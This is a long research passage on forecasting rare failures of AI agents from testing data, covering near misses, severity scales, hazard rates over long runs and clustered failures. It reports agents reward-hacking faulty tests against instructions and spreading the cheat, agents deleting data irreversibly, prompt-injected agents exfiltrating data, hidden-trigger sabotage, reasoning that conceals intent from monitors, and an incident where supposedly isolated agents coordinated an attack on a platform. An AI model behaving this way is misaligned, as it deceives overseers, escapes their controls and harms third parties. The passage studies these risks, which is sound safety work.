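Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, considered a classifier with an added step that rounds each pixel to one of a few hundred levels. The classifier's output then stays constant between levels and jumps at the boundaries, so the slope is zero at almost every random point. CLEVER would rate the classifier as extremely robust, although the rounding barely changes what an attacker can do. Sudden jumps violate the method's assumptions, but Goodfellow showed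 that very steep, narrow ramps satisfy them and are just as hard to find by random sampling. He noted that CLEVER only estimates a bound, and in either case the user gets no warning that the estimate is wrong.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replies that CLEVER was designed for people who can inspect the whole network. Someone who knows about the rounding step can calculate the slopes as though it were absent. When this was done for 100 images, adding the rounding step no longer raised the scores. This is a reasonable fix for a known rounding step, but an evaluator looking for an unknown trigger doesn't know what to remove. CLEVER also sampled close to alterations that would fool the classifier, and could still miss the danger. Adding more relevant queries therefore won't help if the score stays flat until the failure.

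### Near misses for agents

For an agent that might delete important data, near misses could include writing a delete command that a permission check blocks, deleting a file and then restoring it, or giving a forbidden command a 5% probability before choosing something else. These are all informative if serious deletions usually come from carelessness or confusion. A blocked command is a particularly good near miss because only the permission check prevented the harm.

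Deception is harder to score. One possible measure is the probability that the agent makes a false statement when it reports its results. Another is how often its written reasoning shows it considering hiding something. The second measure depends on the agent writing such thoughts down, which GPT-6 Astra seems less likely to do than its predecessor, so a fall in visible near misses might mean only that the agent reveals less.

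Researchers have started to build graded severity scales for agents. The most detailed of these comes from Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, who rates each run by its worst action:

| Level | Worst outcome of the run |
|---|---|
| L0 | No harmful effect |
| L1 | Harmful attempt that a safeguard blocked |
| L2 | Reversible harm to the user alone |
| L3 | Irreversible harm to the user alone |
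| L4 | Harm that reaches other people or shared data |
| L5 | Wider access or privileges for someone |
| L6 | A chain of increasingly harmful actions |

He applied the scale to office agents that read emails and files containing an attacker's hidden instructions. One defence removed dangerous tools, such as the one for sending email, and the attack's success rate, as usually measured, fell from 40% to zero. With the graded scale, he found a run in which the agent still reached the attacker by adding the attacker's address to a calendar invitation, a route the usual measure did not cover.

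The results also show why such a scale may not support extrapolation. Without defences, three of the four models stayed at L0 in every run, so there was no tail to fit. The fourth, GPT-4o mini, reached L3 in 8% of its runs, L4 in 60% and L6 in 2%. These levels largely reflected what the attacker's hidden instructions were meant to achieve, such as deleting a file or sending data out, so an L3 run was not an L6 run that had stopped early. Extrapolation would require a measure of how close each run came to a worse outcome, which a severity scale does not provide.

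Automated judges may also be least reliable at the top of the scale. The three language models that Owiredu-Ashley used as judges agreed well with his rule-based ratings overall, but they rated every L6 chain as L4. An evaluator who relied on them would have recorded no L6 chains and so missed the most severe part of the tail.

Other scales have more steps but similar problems. The judge in *ANCHOR* (2026) rates from 0 to 100 how much an agent's work would help someone carry out a harmful request. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses the same range for harm that nobody requested, giving 50 to partly harmful behaviour and 25 to runs with some confusion or a slightly poor approach but no harmful action. Some of the runs scored 25 may be near misses, but others are probably just clumsy, so a tail fitted to both kinds could mostly describe clumsiness.

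A single risk figure doesn't show whether violations are frequent and minor or rare and severe. One definition of risk in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) is the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. By this definition, an agent that commits a trivial violation (severity 0.01) in 10% of runs has the same risk, 0.001, as one that causes a disaster (severity 1) in one run in 1,000.

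### Deliberate and triggered misbehaviour

The agent described earlier, which behaves well until it recognises an opportunity for sabotage, may leave no near misses. Supporters of extrapolation can reply that language models rarely change so abruptly from good to harmful behaviour, and that a model with a conditional tendency to do harm may also be slightly more likely to act harmfully in similar situations. This argument is plausible for habits that a model picked up by accident in training, but weaker for a model that recognises tests or for a trigger that someone deliberately made precise.

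The closest evidence comes from the password game. In one version, Schwarzer and Niekum tested only the mildest kind of prompt and kept the other kinds, including the optimised strings, for deployment. No mild prompt had more than a 0.7% chance of extracting the password, while optimised strings exceeded 50% for 25 of the 40 passwords. The forecasts were too low in 67 of 70 cases, typically by a factor of about 5,000. This is a severe test because a search algorithm had tuned the strings to the model, but it still shows that weak attacks can give very little warning of a strong one.

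The rule of three has an advantage here because it covers all failure modes at once, whatever their mechanism, provided the test can include their triggers. It can't account for an agent that waits for a date after its release, or for access that no test environment grants. Tests that use replayed conversations or altered models can also miss a trigger.

An evaluator could therefore report both a tail forecast for the failure modes that left near misses and the rule-of-three bound for everything else. After 1,000 clean queries, the bound is 0.3%. If the tail forecast is one in a million, readers can see that most of the apparent safety depends on assuming that the test missed nothing important.

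A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for estimating unseen species can help check that assumption. The evaluator sorts the test queries into kinds and counts the queries that are the only one of their kind. If 20 of 1,000 queries are, about 2% of deployment queries probably belong to kinds that the test lacks. The estimate depends on how finely the evaluator divides the kinds, and it doesn't show whether the missing kinds are dangerous.

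### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most direct evidence would be tail forecasts that developers register before deployment and check afterwards. OpenAI registered forecasts for GPT-5.4, but they did not extrapolate a tail. A useful registration would specify the score, the fitting method and the definition of failure, and would give both a best estimate and an upper limit. If 20 independent forecasts each have a calibrated 95% upper limit, the chance that four or more of the true values will exceed their limits is less than 2%, so four such misses would be strong evidence that the method underestimates risk.

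Developers should also check how runs similar to each serious failure scored in the test. High scores would mean the near misses were informative, even if the forecast rate was wrong. But fitting a better curve would not have helped if the scores were ordinary. A few dozen cases might be enough to show which pattern is more common for a given type of failure, and it could well differ between careless deletion and deliberate deception.

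Deliberate misbehaviour may be too rare, or too well hidden, for deployment records to show whether near misses foretell it. Researchers could instead train some models to misbehave in response to secret triggers, some precise and some vague, and leave other models unchanged. A separate team would then score ordinary test runs for near misses and forecast each model's failure rate without knowing which models had triggers. If the forecasts were no higher for the models with triggers, near misses would have given no warning. If they were higher only for the models with vague triggers, extrapolation may work for failures with vague triggers but not for those with precise ones.

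## Whether the chance of failure stays constant during a long run

Agents may work for much longer at a stretch in deployment than in testing. Suppose an evaluator knows from thousands of one-hour runs that 1% fail. How often a 100-hour run would fail depends on whether the risk stays the same, falls or rises after the first hour, which one-hour runs can't show.

### Constant, falling and rising hazards

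The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. It may fall during a run if most failures come from misunderstanding the task, since an agent that has understood the task has avoided the main cause of failure. It may rise if small mistakes accumulate or if the agent loses track of its earlier work.

The Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts, covers all three cases. It gives the chance of getting through t hours without a failure as

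S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale and k is the shape. The hazard rate is proportional to t^(k−1), so it falls over time when k is below 1, stays constant when k is 1 and rises when k is above 1. (This shape is unrelated to ξ, the shape of a tail.)

In a Weibull model, the chance that a run lasts t hours without failing is exp(−(t/s)^k), where s is the scale in hours and k is the shape. If 1% of runs fail within the first hour, then (1/s)^k is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. At 100 hours, (t/s)^k is larger by a factor of 100^k, which is about 25 for a shape of 0.7, 100 for a shape of 1 and about 398 for a shape of 1.3.

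| Shape k | Hazard at hour 100, compared with hour 1 | Chance of failure in 100 hours, if 1% in the first hour | Chance of failure in 100 hours, if one in a million in the first hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | One quarter | 22% | 25 in a million |
| 1 | The same | 63% | 100 in a million |
| 1.3 | Four times | 98% | 400 in a million |

If each one-hour run has a 1% chance of failure, a hundred separate runs have a 63% chance of at least one failure. This holds however the hazard changes over a longer run, because each one-hour run starts afresh. Hours from short runs can therefore stand in for hours from long runs only if the hazard is constant.

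If a failure has a 1% chance of occurring in the first hour, a few long runs can help a lot in estimating the shape. Ten runs of 100 hours take as many agent-hours as 1,000 one-hour runs, and they would produce about two failures with a shape of 0.7, six with a shape of 1 and ten with a shape of 1.3. But if the chance in the first hour is one in a million, ten long runs will almost certainly produce no failures with any of these shapes. The evaluator would have to use a shape estimated from more common failures. Most of the available data are about the most common failure, not completing the task.

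### METR's time horizon and Ord's half-life

The best-known data come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to attempt it. They then have an agent try each task six times and fit a curve to its success rate:

S(t) = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β].

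Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as t increases, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study in March 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks.

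Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, pointed out that a constant hazard fitted METR's original data about as well as METR's own curve did. With a constant hazard, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time, and its 50% horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks. Ord thought a constant hazard would make sense if long tasks were chains of subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task.

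If the hazard is constant, one horizon determines all the others. The horizon for a success rate p is ln p / ln 0.5 times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should then be 32% of the 50% horizon, but METR measured 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Under the same formula, a 50% horizon of 27 hours gives a 99.99% horizon of about 14 seconds, so the agent would fail about once in 10,000 attempts at tasks that take a person that long.

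In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard probably falls during a task. New Weibull fits to METR's data had given a shape parameter below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. He also noted that METR's curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve, and that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon was only a twentieth as long as METR's. The next table shows how far three such curves diverge when all have a 50% horizon of 27 hours.

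| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 14 seconds |
| METR's curve with β = 1 | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Weibull with k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

If the hazard falls during a run, the forecast for short tasks is worse, because more of the risk comes at the start. A horizon of 0.04 seconds has no practical meaning, and the 14-second figure has none either unless someone tests it. By the rule of three, showing that an agent fails at most once in 10,000 attempts at 14-second tasks would take 30,000 attempts without a failure.

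METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Estimating them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 1% of the tasks were impossible because of a bug, no agent could reach 99% at any length. METR (2026) also warns that its curve has too few parameters to fit easy and hard tasks separately, so an agent that improves on tasks it rarely completes can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

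### Differences in difficulty between tasks

We can't tell from a success rate that falls with task length whether the chance of failure changes during a run. Suppose that half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 0.1 failures an hour and the other half have a constant hazard of 1. The average hazard at the start is 0.55. Nearly all the runs that last five hours without failing are on the easier tasks, so the average hazard among them is 0.11, even though the hazard on each task stayed the same.

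Statisticians call such hidden differences frailty, a term from the study of human mortality, where the frailest people tend to die first. Ord raised the possibility in a footnote in 2025, and METR's data contain direct evidence of these differences. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, performed on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

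Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, calculated how much frailty, the variation in hazard between tasks, can obscure how the hazard changes within a task. In the simplest case, every task has a constant hazard, and the hazards of different tasks follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/h. The average success rate at length t is then h/(h + t), which is METR's curve with β = 1. Littlewood and Strigini used the same calculation for a system with an unknown failure rate.

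More generally, Zhao gives each task its own multiplier Z, so that a run succeeds with probability e^(−Z(t/s)^k). With a suitable distribution of Z, any within-task shape k of at least β can produce METR's curve. When β is 0.8, for example, shapes of 0.8, 1 and 2 can all produce exactly the same curve, so the hazard within a task may be falling, constant or rising, and more data of the same kind wouldn't show which. A Weibull fit has the same limitation, since a fitted shape of 0.6 shows only that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and varying difficulty, the Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53.

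An evaluator who only wants the average failure rate, for the same mix of tasks at lengths already tested, can read it off the curve without knowing what causes the curve's shape. The cause matters when deployment runs are longer than any in the test, or when a developer is deciding whether to break long runs into shorter ones. Restarting an agent reduces failures if the hazard rises within a run and may increase them if the hazard falls. If the hazard only appears to fall because of differences between tasks, restarting makes no difference.

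### What repeated runs can add

Running the same task twice helps to separate the two explanations, because both runs face the same difficulty. In Zhao's model, two independent runs both succeed with probability

[e^(−Z(t/s)^k)]² = e^(−2Z(t/s)^k),

which is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. An evaluator can therefore count how often two runs of a one-hour task both succeed, then find the task length at which single runs succeed equally often. That length is two hours if the hazard is constant, 2.7 hours if the shape is 0.7 and 1.7 hours if it is 1.3.

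Zhao applied this to two overlapping public releases of METR's data, which together contain more than 60,000 runs. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the newer release, the typical estimated shape was about 1.5, which would mean a rising hazard. Among models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the evidence for a rise was statistically clear for nine of ten in the newer release and all five in the older one.

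This result is fragile. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on, he found clear evidence of a rising hazard for three of the five older models and none of the ten newer ones. Runs launched together may also share failures, which would make the hazard seem to rise more than it does. When he compared only runs from different batches, all five older models still showed a clear rise. He could test only five of the newer models this way, and three of them showed a clear rise. Overall, these results are stronger evidence against Ord's case for a falling hazard than they are for a rising one.

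### The first steps of a longer task

Reading these estimates as a hazard within a run also requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. If long tasks are harder from the first minute, the success rate will fall steeply with task length even when the hazard stays constant within each run.

METR's data can't settle whether the chance of failure stays constant during a run, because each task exists at only one length. Drawing a single survival curve through the results assumes that every short task is like the beginning of a longer one. A longer task with a higher success rate than a shorter one would contradict this assumption. But if success falls steadily with length, a single curve can always fit the results, and no statistical method that uses only final outcomes can detect that the assumption is false.

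Zhao therefore ran four preregistered experiments on a task that he could lengthen without changing its beginning. The model received a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step, it multiplied the previous result by a number from one list and added a number from the other. A 24-step task was the first 24 steps of a 48-step task. Each experiment used 100 new chains of calculations, with eight runs per chain at each length.

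The prefix assumption failed in all four experiments. In the pilot, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48, a drop of 15.5 percentage points on identical calculations. In the next two experiments with the same model, the drop was between 9.5 and 14 points. In the fourth, gpt-oss-20b did tasks of 48 or 96 steps, and its accuracy on the first 48 was 31.5 points lower in the longer task.

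Longer tasks came with longer lists, which were the largest single cause of the drop in accuracy. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt but accounted for most of its drop. They accounted for about half of the drop for gpt-oss-20b, and asking it for more steps also seemed to lower accuracy. An agent's early steps could similarly become less accurate if a bigger project gives it more files and instructions to read at the start.

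The hazard also rose within the longer runs, and this finding doesn't depend on the prefix assumption. Together, the two effects would have made a forecast based on short tasks much too optimistic. With a constant hazard, the pilot's 24-step results imply a success rate of at least 76% on 48 steps, but Zhao's figures imply that the actual rate was at most 22%.

Qwen3-8B's error rate returned to about the level of a short task when it was given steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result. A developer could copy this by dividing long runs into shorter ones, but would have to check the work at each handover. The experiments used arithmetic problems and two open models without tools, so the size of the effects may be very different for agents. They still show that testing on short tasks can miss much of the risk in longer ones.

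### Studies of longer and longer tasks

Two other studies report that reliability falls quickly as tasks get longer. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four groups by how long each would take a person. Each model tried each task three times with each of two agent set-ups, giving 23,392 completed runs. The table gives the average success rates with the simpler set-up.

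| Human time | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% |

The decline depended heavily on the kind of work. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, the average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the score in document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

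Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than a constant chance of failure per step would predict. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the shortest tasks, so they predicted that it would complete 0.758⁴, or 33%, of the tasks that take a human 30 to 120 minutes. It completed 22%. But an exponent of 4 is right only if these tasks are four times as long as the shortest ones, and they take a human at least six times as long. An exponent of 6 gives 19%, which is below the observed rate.

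The longest tasks take humans at least 24 times as long as the shortest. GLM-4.5 Air completed 94.9% of the shortest tasks, so under a constant hazard it would complete at most 28% of the longest, but it completed 66.7%. The higher success rate could mean either that the hazard falls during a task or that the tasks differ in difficulty.

The number of steps is yet another measure of task length. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks that take a person equally long need 15 to 25. An evaluator could therefore find that the hazard rises with human time but falls with the number of steps, or the reverse.

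Some of the study's results also suggest that the prefix assumption fails for agents. Llama 3.3 70B completed 37.4% of the 30-to-120-minute tasks and 54.5% of the longest ones, which shouldn't happen if longer tasks are shorter ones with more work added. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it finished the first subtask rose from 1% for the shortest tasks to 25% for the longest. Khanal and colleagues attribute such early failures to mistakes that persist from step to step, but they could equally mean that long tasks are harder from the start. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it used different tasks for different lengths.

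*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) controlled the number of steps directly. It analysed 10,664 runs of nine mostly older or smaller models on four kinds of artificial task. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant chance of failure per step fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden threshold. But on the one task that required the model to choose its own tool calls, some declines were much more abrupt. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of eight-step runs. With a constant chance of failure per step, it would have succeeded in about 76% of 16-step runs, but it succeeded in only 13%.

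Mittal also concludes that the hazard rises during a run, because accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. The drop in accuracy doesn't show this, since an early mistake can spoil the steps after it even if the hazard is constant. Suppose a run with no mistakes so far has a 5% chance of making one at each step, and every step after the first mistake is wrong. Over 30 steps, average accuracy would fall from 76% in the first third to 27% in the last, with no change in the hazard. To measure the hazard at a given step, one has to take only the runs with no earlier mistake and find the share that make their first mistake there.

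*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that this carry-over is strong in realistic work. In software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5% and 58%.

Frailty may also explain why Mittal forecasts 42% success over eight steps from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, even though 0.61⁸ is only 2%. If the 42% is an average over models and tasks with very different reliabilities, the most reliable combinations of model and task would account for nearly all the successes. The forecast could then fall slowly, to 24% at 100 steps, even if each combination had a constant hazard.

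In one experiment, Mittal shortened the history available to the models, and success fell more steeply with the number of steps. Agents on long runs often have to drop or condense old material to save space, so they may have the same problem. A one-hour test that never fills the agent's memory would not reveal it.

### Failing to finish and doing harm

Nearly all of this evidence is about whether agents finish their tasks. But an agent can fail at a task harmlessly or cause serious damage while completing it. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, in a run that still counted as a success.

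An audit of 2,518 runs found 65 unsafe actions, or about 26 for every 1,000 runs. Three-quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent didn't acknowledge any risk. Many came late in long runs, when the agent was running out of room and cleared files to keep going. Running out of room is a plausible reason for the hazard of harmful actions to rise during a run.

A count of late incidents isn't enough to establish that the chance of failure rises, because the count also depends on how many runs last that long. Suppose 1,000 runs produce five harmful actions in their first hour, and the 200 runs still going produce four in their tenth. The counts are almost equal, but the hourly chance of failure has risen from 0.5% to 2%. An evaluator needs to record when each harmful action occurred and how many runs were still active at that point. Simple keyword searches won't reliably find the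 harmful actions, since one missed 77% of the unsafe actions in the audit.

Estimates of how risk changes during a run may be wrong for harmful actions if they are based on unfinished tasks. A coding agent might touch a live database only in the last stage of a project, so its risk of damaging that database would be close to zero until that point. An agent that fails early would never reach that stage. As models get better at finishing long tasks, more runs will reach it, and harm per run could increase even while task failures become rarer.

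Even if the chance of harm in each hour stays constant, an agent that works for longer is more likely to cause harm during a run. If an agent has a one-in-100,000 chance of taking a harmful action in each hour and usually breaks down after two hours, about one run in 50,000 causes harm. A successor with the same hourly risk that keeps working for 20 hours causes harm in about one run in 5,000.

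## Whether failures come singly or in clusters

The formulas for combining many runs assume that a failure in one run doesn't change the chance of failure in another. Copies of a model can satisfy this assumption even though they share weights. If a model fails on one task in 10,000, and its copies receive unrelated tasks and never interact, their failures are independent. Failures cluster when something triggers the same flaw in many copies at once, such as a broken tool they all use or a prompt that becomes popular, or when one agent's failure makes other agents more likely to fail.

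### The extremal index

Suppose that n runs each fail with probability p, and that failures come in clusters of ten on average. The expected number of failures is still np, but the expected number of clusters is only np/10. The extremal index θ is the inverse of the average cluster size, so here it is 0.1. If the clusters occur independently of one another, the chance of a clean record is the chance of no clusters, which is about

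e^(−npθ).

*Some variations on the extremal index* (Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which each value in a series is the highest of three successive random numbers. One very high number then appears three times in a row, so the extremal index θ is 1/3.

Clustering can greatly raise the chance of a period without failures. If a deployment has ten expected failures and they are independent, the chance of seeing none is e^(−10), or about 0.005%. If they come in clusters of ten, the deployment has one expected cluster, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−1), or about 37%. The mean is still ten failures because deployments with any failures average about 16.

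Clustering also weakens the rule of three. Setting e^(−npθ) equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on the failure rate of

p ≈ 3/(nθ).

In *Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances*, a study of automatic control systems, Ye and Tang (2026) describe the product of θ and the number of steps as the effective number of independent steps. By the same calculation, 10,000 runs with a θ of 0.1 count as only 1,000 independent runs.

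| Average cluster size | θ | Chance of a clean period with ten expected failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 10,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.005% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 14% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 90% | 3% |

A test with no failures provides no direct data on θ, so an evaluator has to estimate it from milder events or assume a value.

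### Failures and incidents

Clustering weakens the bound on the number of failures, but the original rule of three still applies to incidents if each cluster counts as one incident. After 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 0.03 incidents per 100 runs for any θ, as long as clusters are short compared with the test.

How much clustering matters depends on the decision. If each failure harms a different customer by a similar amount, the developer needs the expected number of failures, and clustering doesn't change it once the failure rate is known. A developer who would have to withdraw the product after any incident needs the chance of at least one, which clustering reduces. Someone deciding how many repair staff to keep ready needs to know how large an incident can get. With ten expected failures, the standard deviation of the count is about 3 if failures are independent and 10 if they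 always come in tens.

The average cluster size isn't enough to estimate harm if damage grows faster than the number of agents involved. Ten agents working together may be able to break into a system that none of them could enter alone, so one cluster of ten could do more harm than ten separate failures.

### Finding the clusters

Declustering means treating a burst of extreme events as a single event. Van Dantzig's group did this by keeping only the highest tide from each storm. *Statistical Inference for Extremes of Stationary Processes* recommends declustering before a peaks-over-threshold fit. The analyst identifies the clusters, fits the generalized Pareto distribution to the highest value in each, and checks how much the cluster estimates depend on the threshold.

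Statisticians have several ways to decide where one cluster ends and the next begins. Suppose an evaluator lists 10,000 agent runs in the order they started and finds eight failures, at runs 1,200, 1,201, 1,204, 1,210, 5,300, 5,302, 8,750 and 8,751.

The blocks method cuts the record into equal blocks and divides the number of blocks that contain a failure by the number of failures. With blocks of 1,000, this gives 3/8, or about 0.38. The runs method, named for unbroken stretches of observations without a failure, starts a new cluster when such a stretch reaches a set length. With a length of 100, it also finds three clusters. With a length of five, the failure at run 1,210 becomes its own cluster, and the estimate of θ rises to 0.5.

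The intervals method, from Ferro and Segers (2003), in *Inference for clusters of extreme values*, estimates θ without first dividing the failures into clusters. If N is the number of failures and Tᵢ are the gaps between successive failures, the estimate is

θ̂ = 2[Σ(Tᵢ − 1)]² / [(N − 1) Σ(Tᵢ − 1)(Tᵢ − 2)],

with any result above 1 counted as 1. Clustering produces many short gaps and a few very long ones, which makes the denominator large compared with the numerator. In the example, the estimate is 0.57.

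The three methods therefore give average cluster sizes between 1.8 and 2.7, a wide range but unsurprising with only three obvious bursts. Ferro and Segers warn that the choice of method often has a significant effect. According to Buriticá and colleagues, practitioners prefer the intervals method because it is less sensitive to its settings.

### Copies that fail on the same task

Copies of a model are most likely to fail together when they face the same situation. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of agents in which one handed its work to the other. When both were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Some of this overlap may come from the second agent inheriting the first one's mistakes. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing that model from a different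 company made no significant further difference.

This matters for developers who use a second copy to check the first. If each copy fails on 1% of tasks and the failures are independent, both fail on one task in 10,000. With a 90% overlap in failures, both fail on about 95 in 10,000.

Testing models in pairs can also understate how often a large group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 maths problems (about 5%), while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted about 2%. Knight and Leveson's finding about human programmers also seems to hold for AI. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that programs written by different coding agents in different programming languages often failed on the same inputs. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that different models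 can also fail together because they rely on the same faulty search index or tool.

A habit that is harmless in one agent can cause a failure when many agents share it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work on a program the same name. In another, agents sharing a limited job queue kept sending automatic requests until they overwhelmed it. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Testing one agent at a time would probably have missed this problem.

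### Failures that spread between agents

Agents that read each other's work can also pass failures on. Suppose that each failing agent causes R others to fail on average. One initial failure then leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on, so the average cluster size is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R),

provided R is below 1. In this simple model, θ is 1 − R. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) uses the same formula for agents that launch other agents and pass on their permissions. Small changes in R matter a great deal when it is close to 1: raising R from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the average cluster from 10 to 20. If R is above 1, a cluster can keep growing until it runs out of agents to reach.

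The average may hide large differences between clusters. In the simulated agent populations of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a few agents did most of the spreading. Most initial failures might therefore cause no others, while an occasional one starts a very large cluster.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how failures spread between agents. It reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, which solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade them to write code specially to pass a test and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, compared with 94% when they saw a teammate's cheat that the system had marked as accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of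 the agents that then saw one still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see its six neighbours' code from the previous round. Each network included one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. When the honest agents stayed silent, 11% of the other 191 agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later, or about 57 agents per network. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

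The comparison between neighbours wasn't randomised, but other experiments changed only what the agents saw, so the evidence that cheating spreads on this kind of task is strong. How far it spreads depends on the model and the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. On the second problem in the network experiment, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

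Because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, the results mainly show how far cheating spreads once it has started. A test of isolated agents measures how often cheating starts. To forecast the failure rate in a connected deployment, an evaluator has to multiply the rate of initial failures by the average cluster size. For example, 10,000 clean runs by isolated agents give an upper bound of 0.03% on initial failures. If each initial failure leads to a cluster of 57 failures, the bound on all failures is about 1.7%.

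### The July 2026 incident

Something similar happened outside a planned experiment in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test in which many tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Of the 533 agents active on their message board while the attack was gathering pace, more than 90% quickly joined in.

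The messages probably caused much of this clustering, since agents joined soon after reading them. But about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model, and many had impossible tasks, so some might have behaved similarly without any contact.

The attack was one incident, so counting its 700 agents as independent failures would be very misleading. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, for example, that count would give a failure rate of 2.3%, with a 95% interval of only about 2.2% to 2.5%. A single incident is compatible with an average of from one incident in 40 such tests to more than five per test. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, so that range can't be narrowed using their report.

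The incident also shows that agents meant to be isolated may not be independent. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, examined publicly available evaluation systems and confirmed that supposedly separate runs in one of them could exchange data. They also tested agents in four set-ups on 20 scenarios. The agents took harmful actions in 0–5% of ordinary tasks, but in 40–95% of cases where they had to continue an already unsafe run. The researchers generated those runs artificially, so the results don't show how often such runs would arise on their own.

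### Estimating the extremal index for agents

To estimate θ, an evaluator has to let failures cluster as they would in deployment. This means putting many agents in a shared environment with the tools, files and message channels they would normally use, and repeating the test in many separate environments, each of which serves as a block. Suppose an evaluator runs 200 environments with 50 agents each and finds a total of 100 failures, spread across 20 of the environments. The estimate of θ is 20/100, or 0.2, so the average cluster has five failures. Putting all 10,000 agents into one environment might produce only one or two large clusters, too few for a useful estimate.

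Serious failures will usually be too rare for this, so the evaluator would have to use milder events, such as blocked commands, and check whether θ changes as the severity threshold rises. The correlation between agents' ordinary scores can't replace this check, because it doesn't determine whether extremes cluster. Buriticá and colleagues discuss a series in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a random shock. Its extremes cluster if the shocks are heavy-tailed, but if the shocks are normally distributed, θ is 1 and the extremes don't cluster, however strong the correlation.

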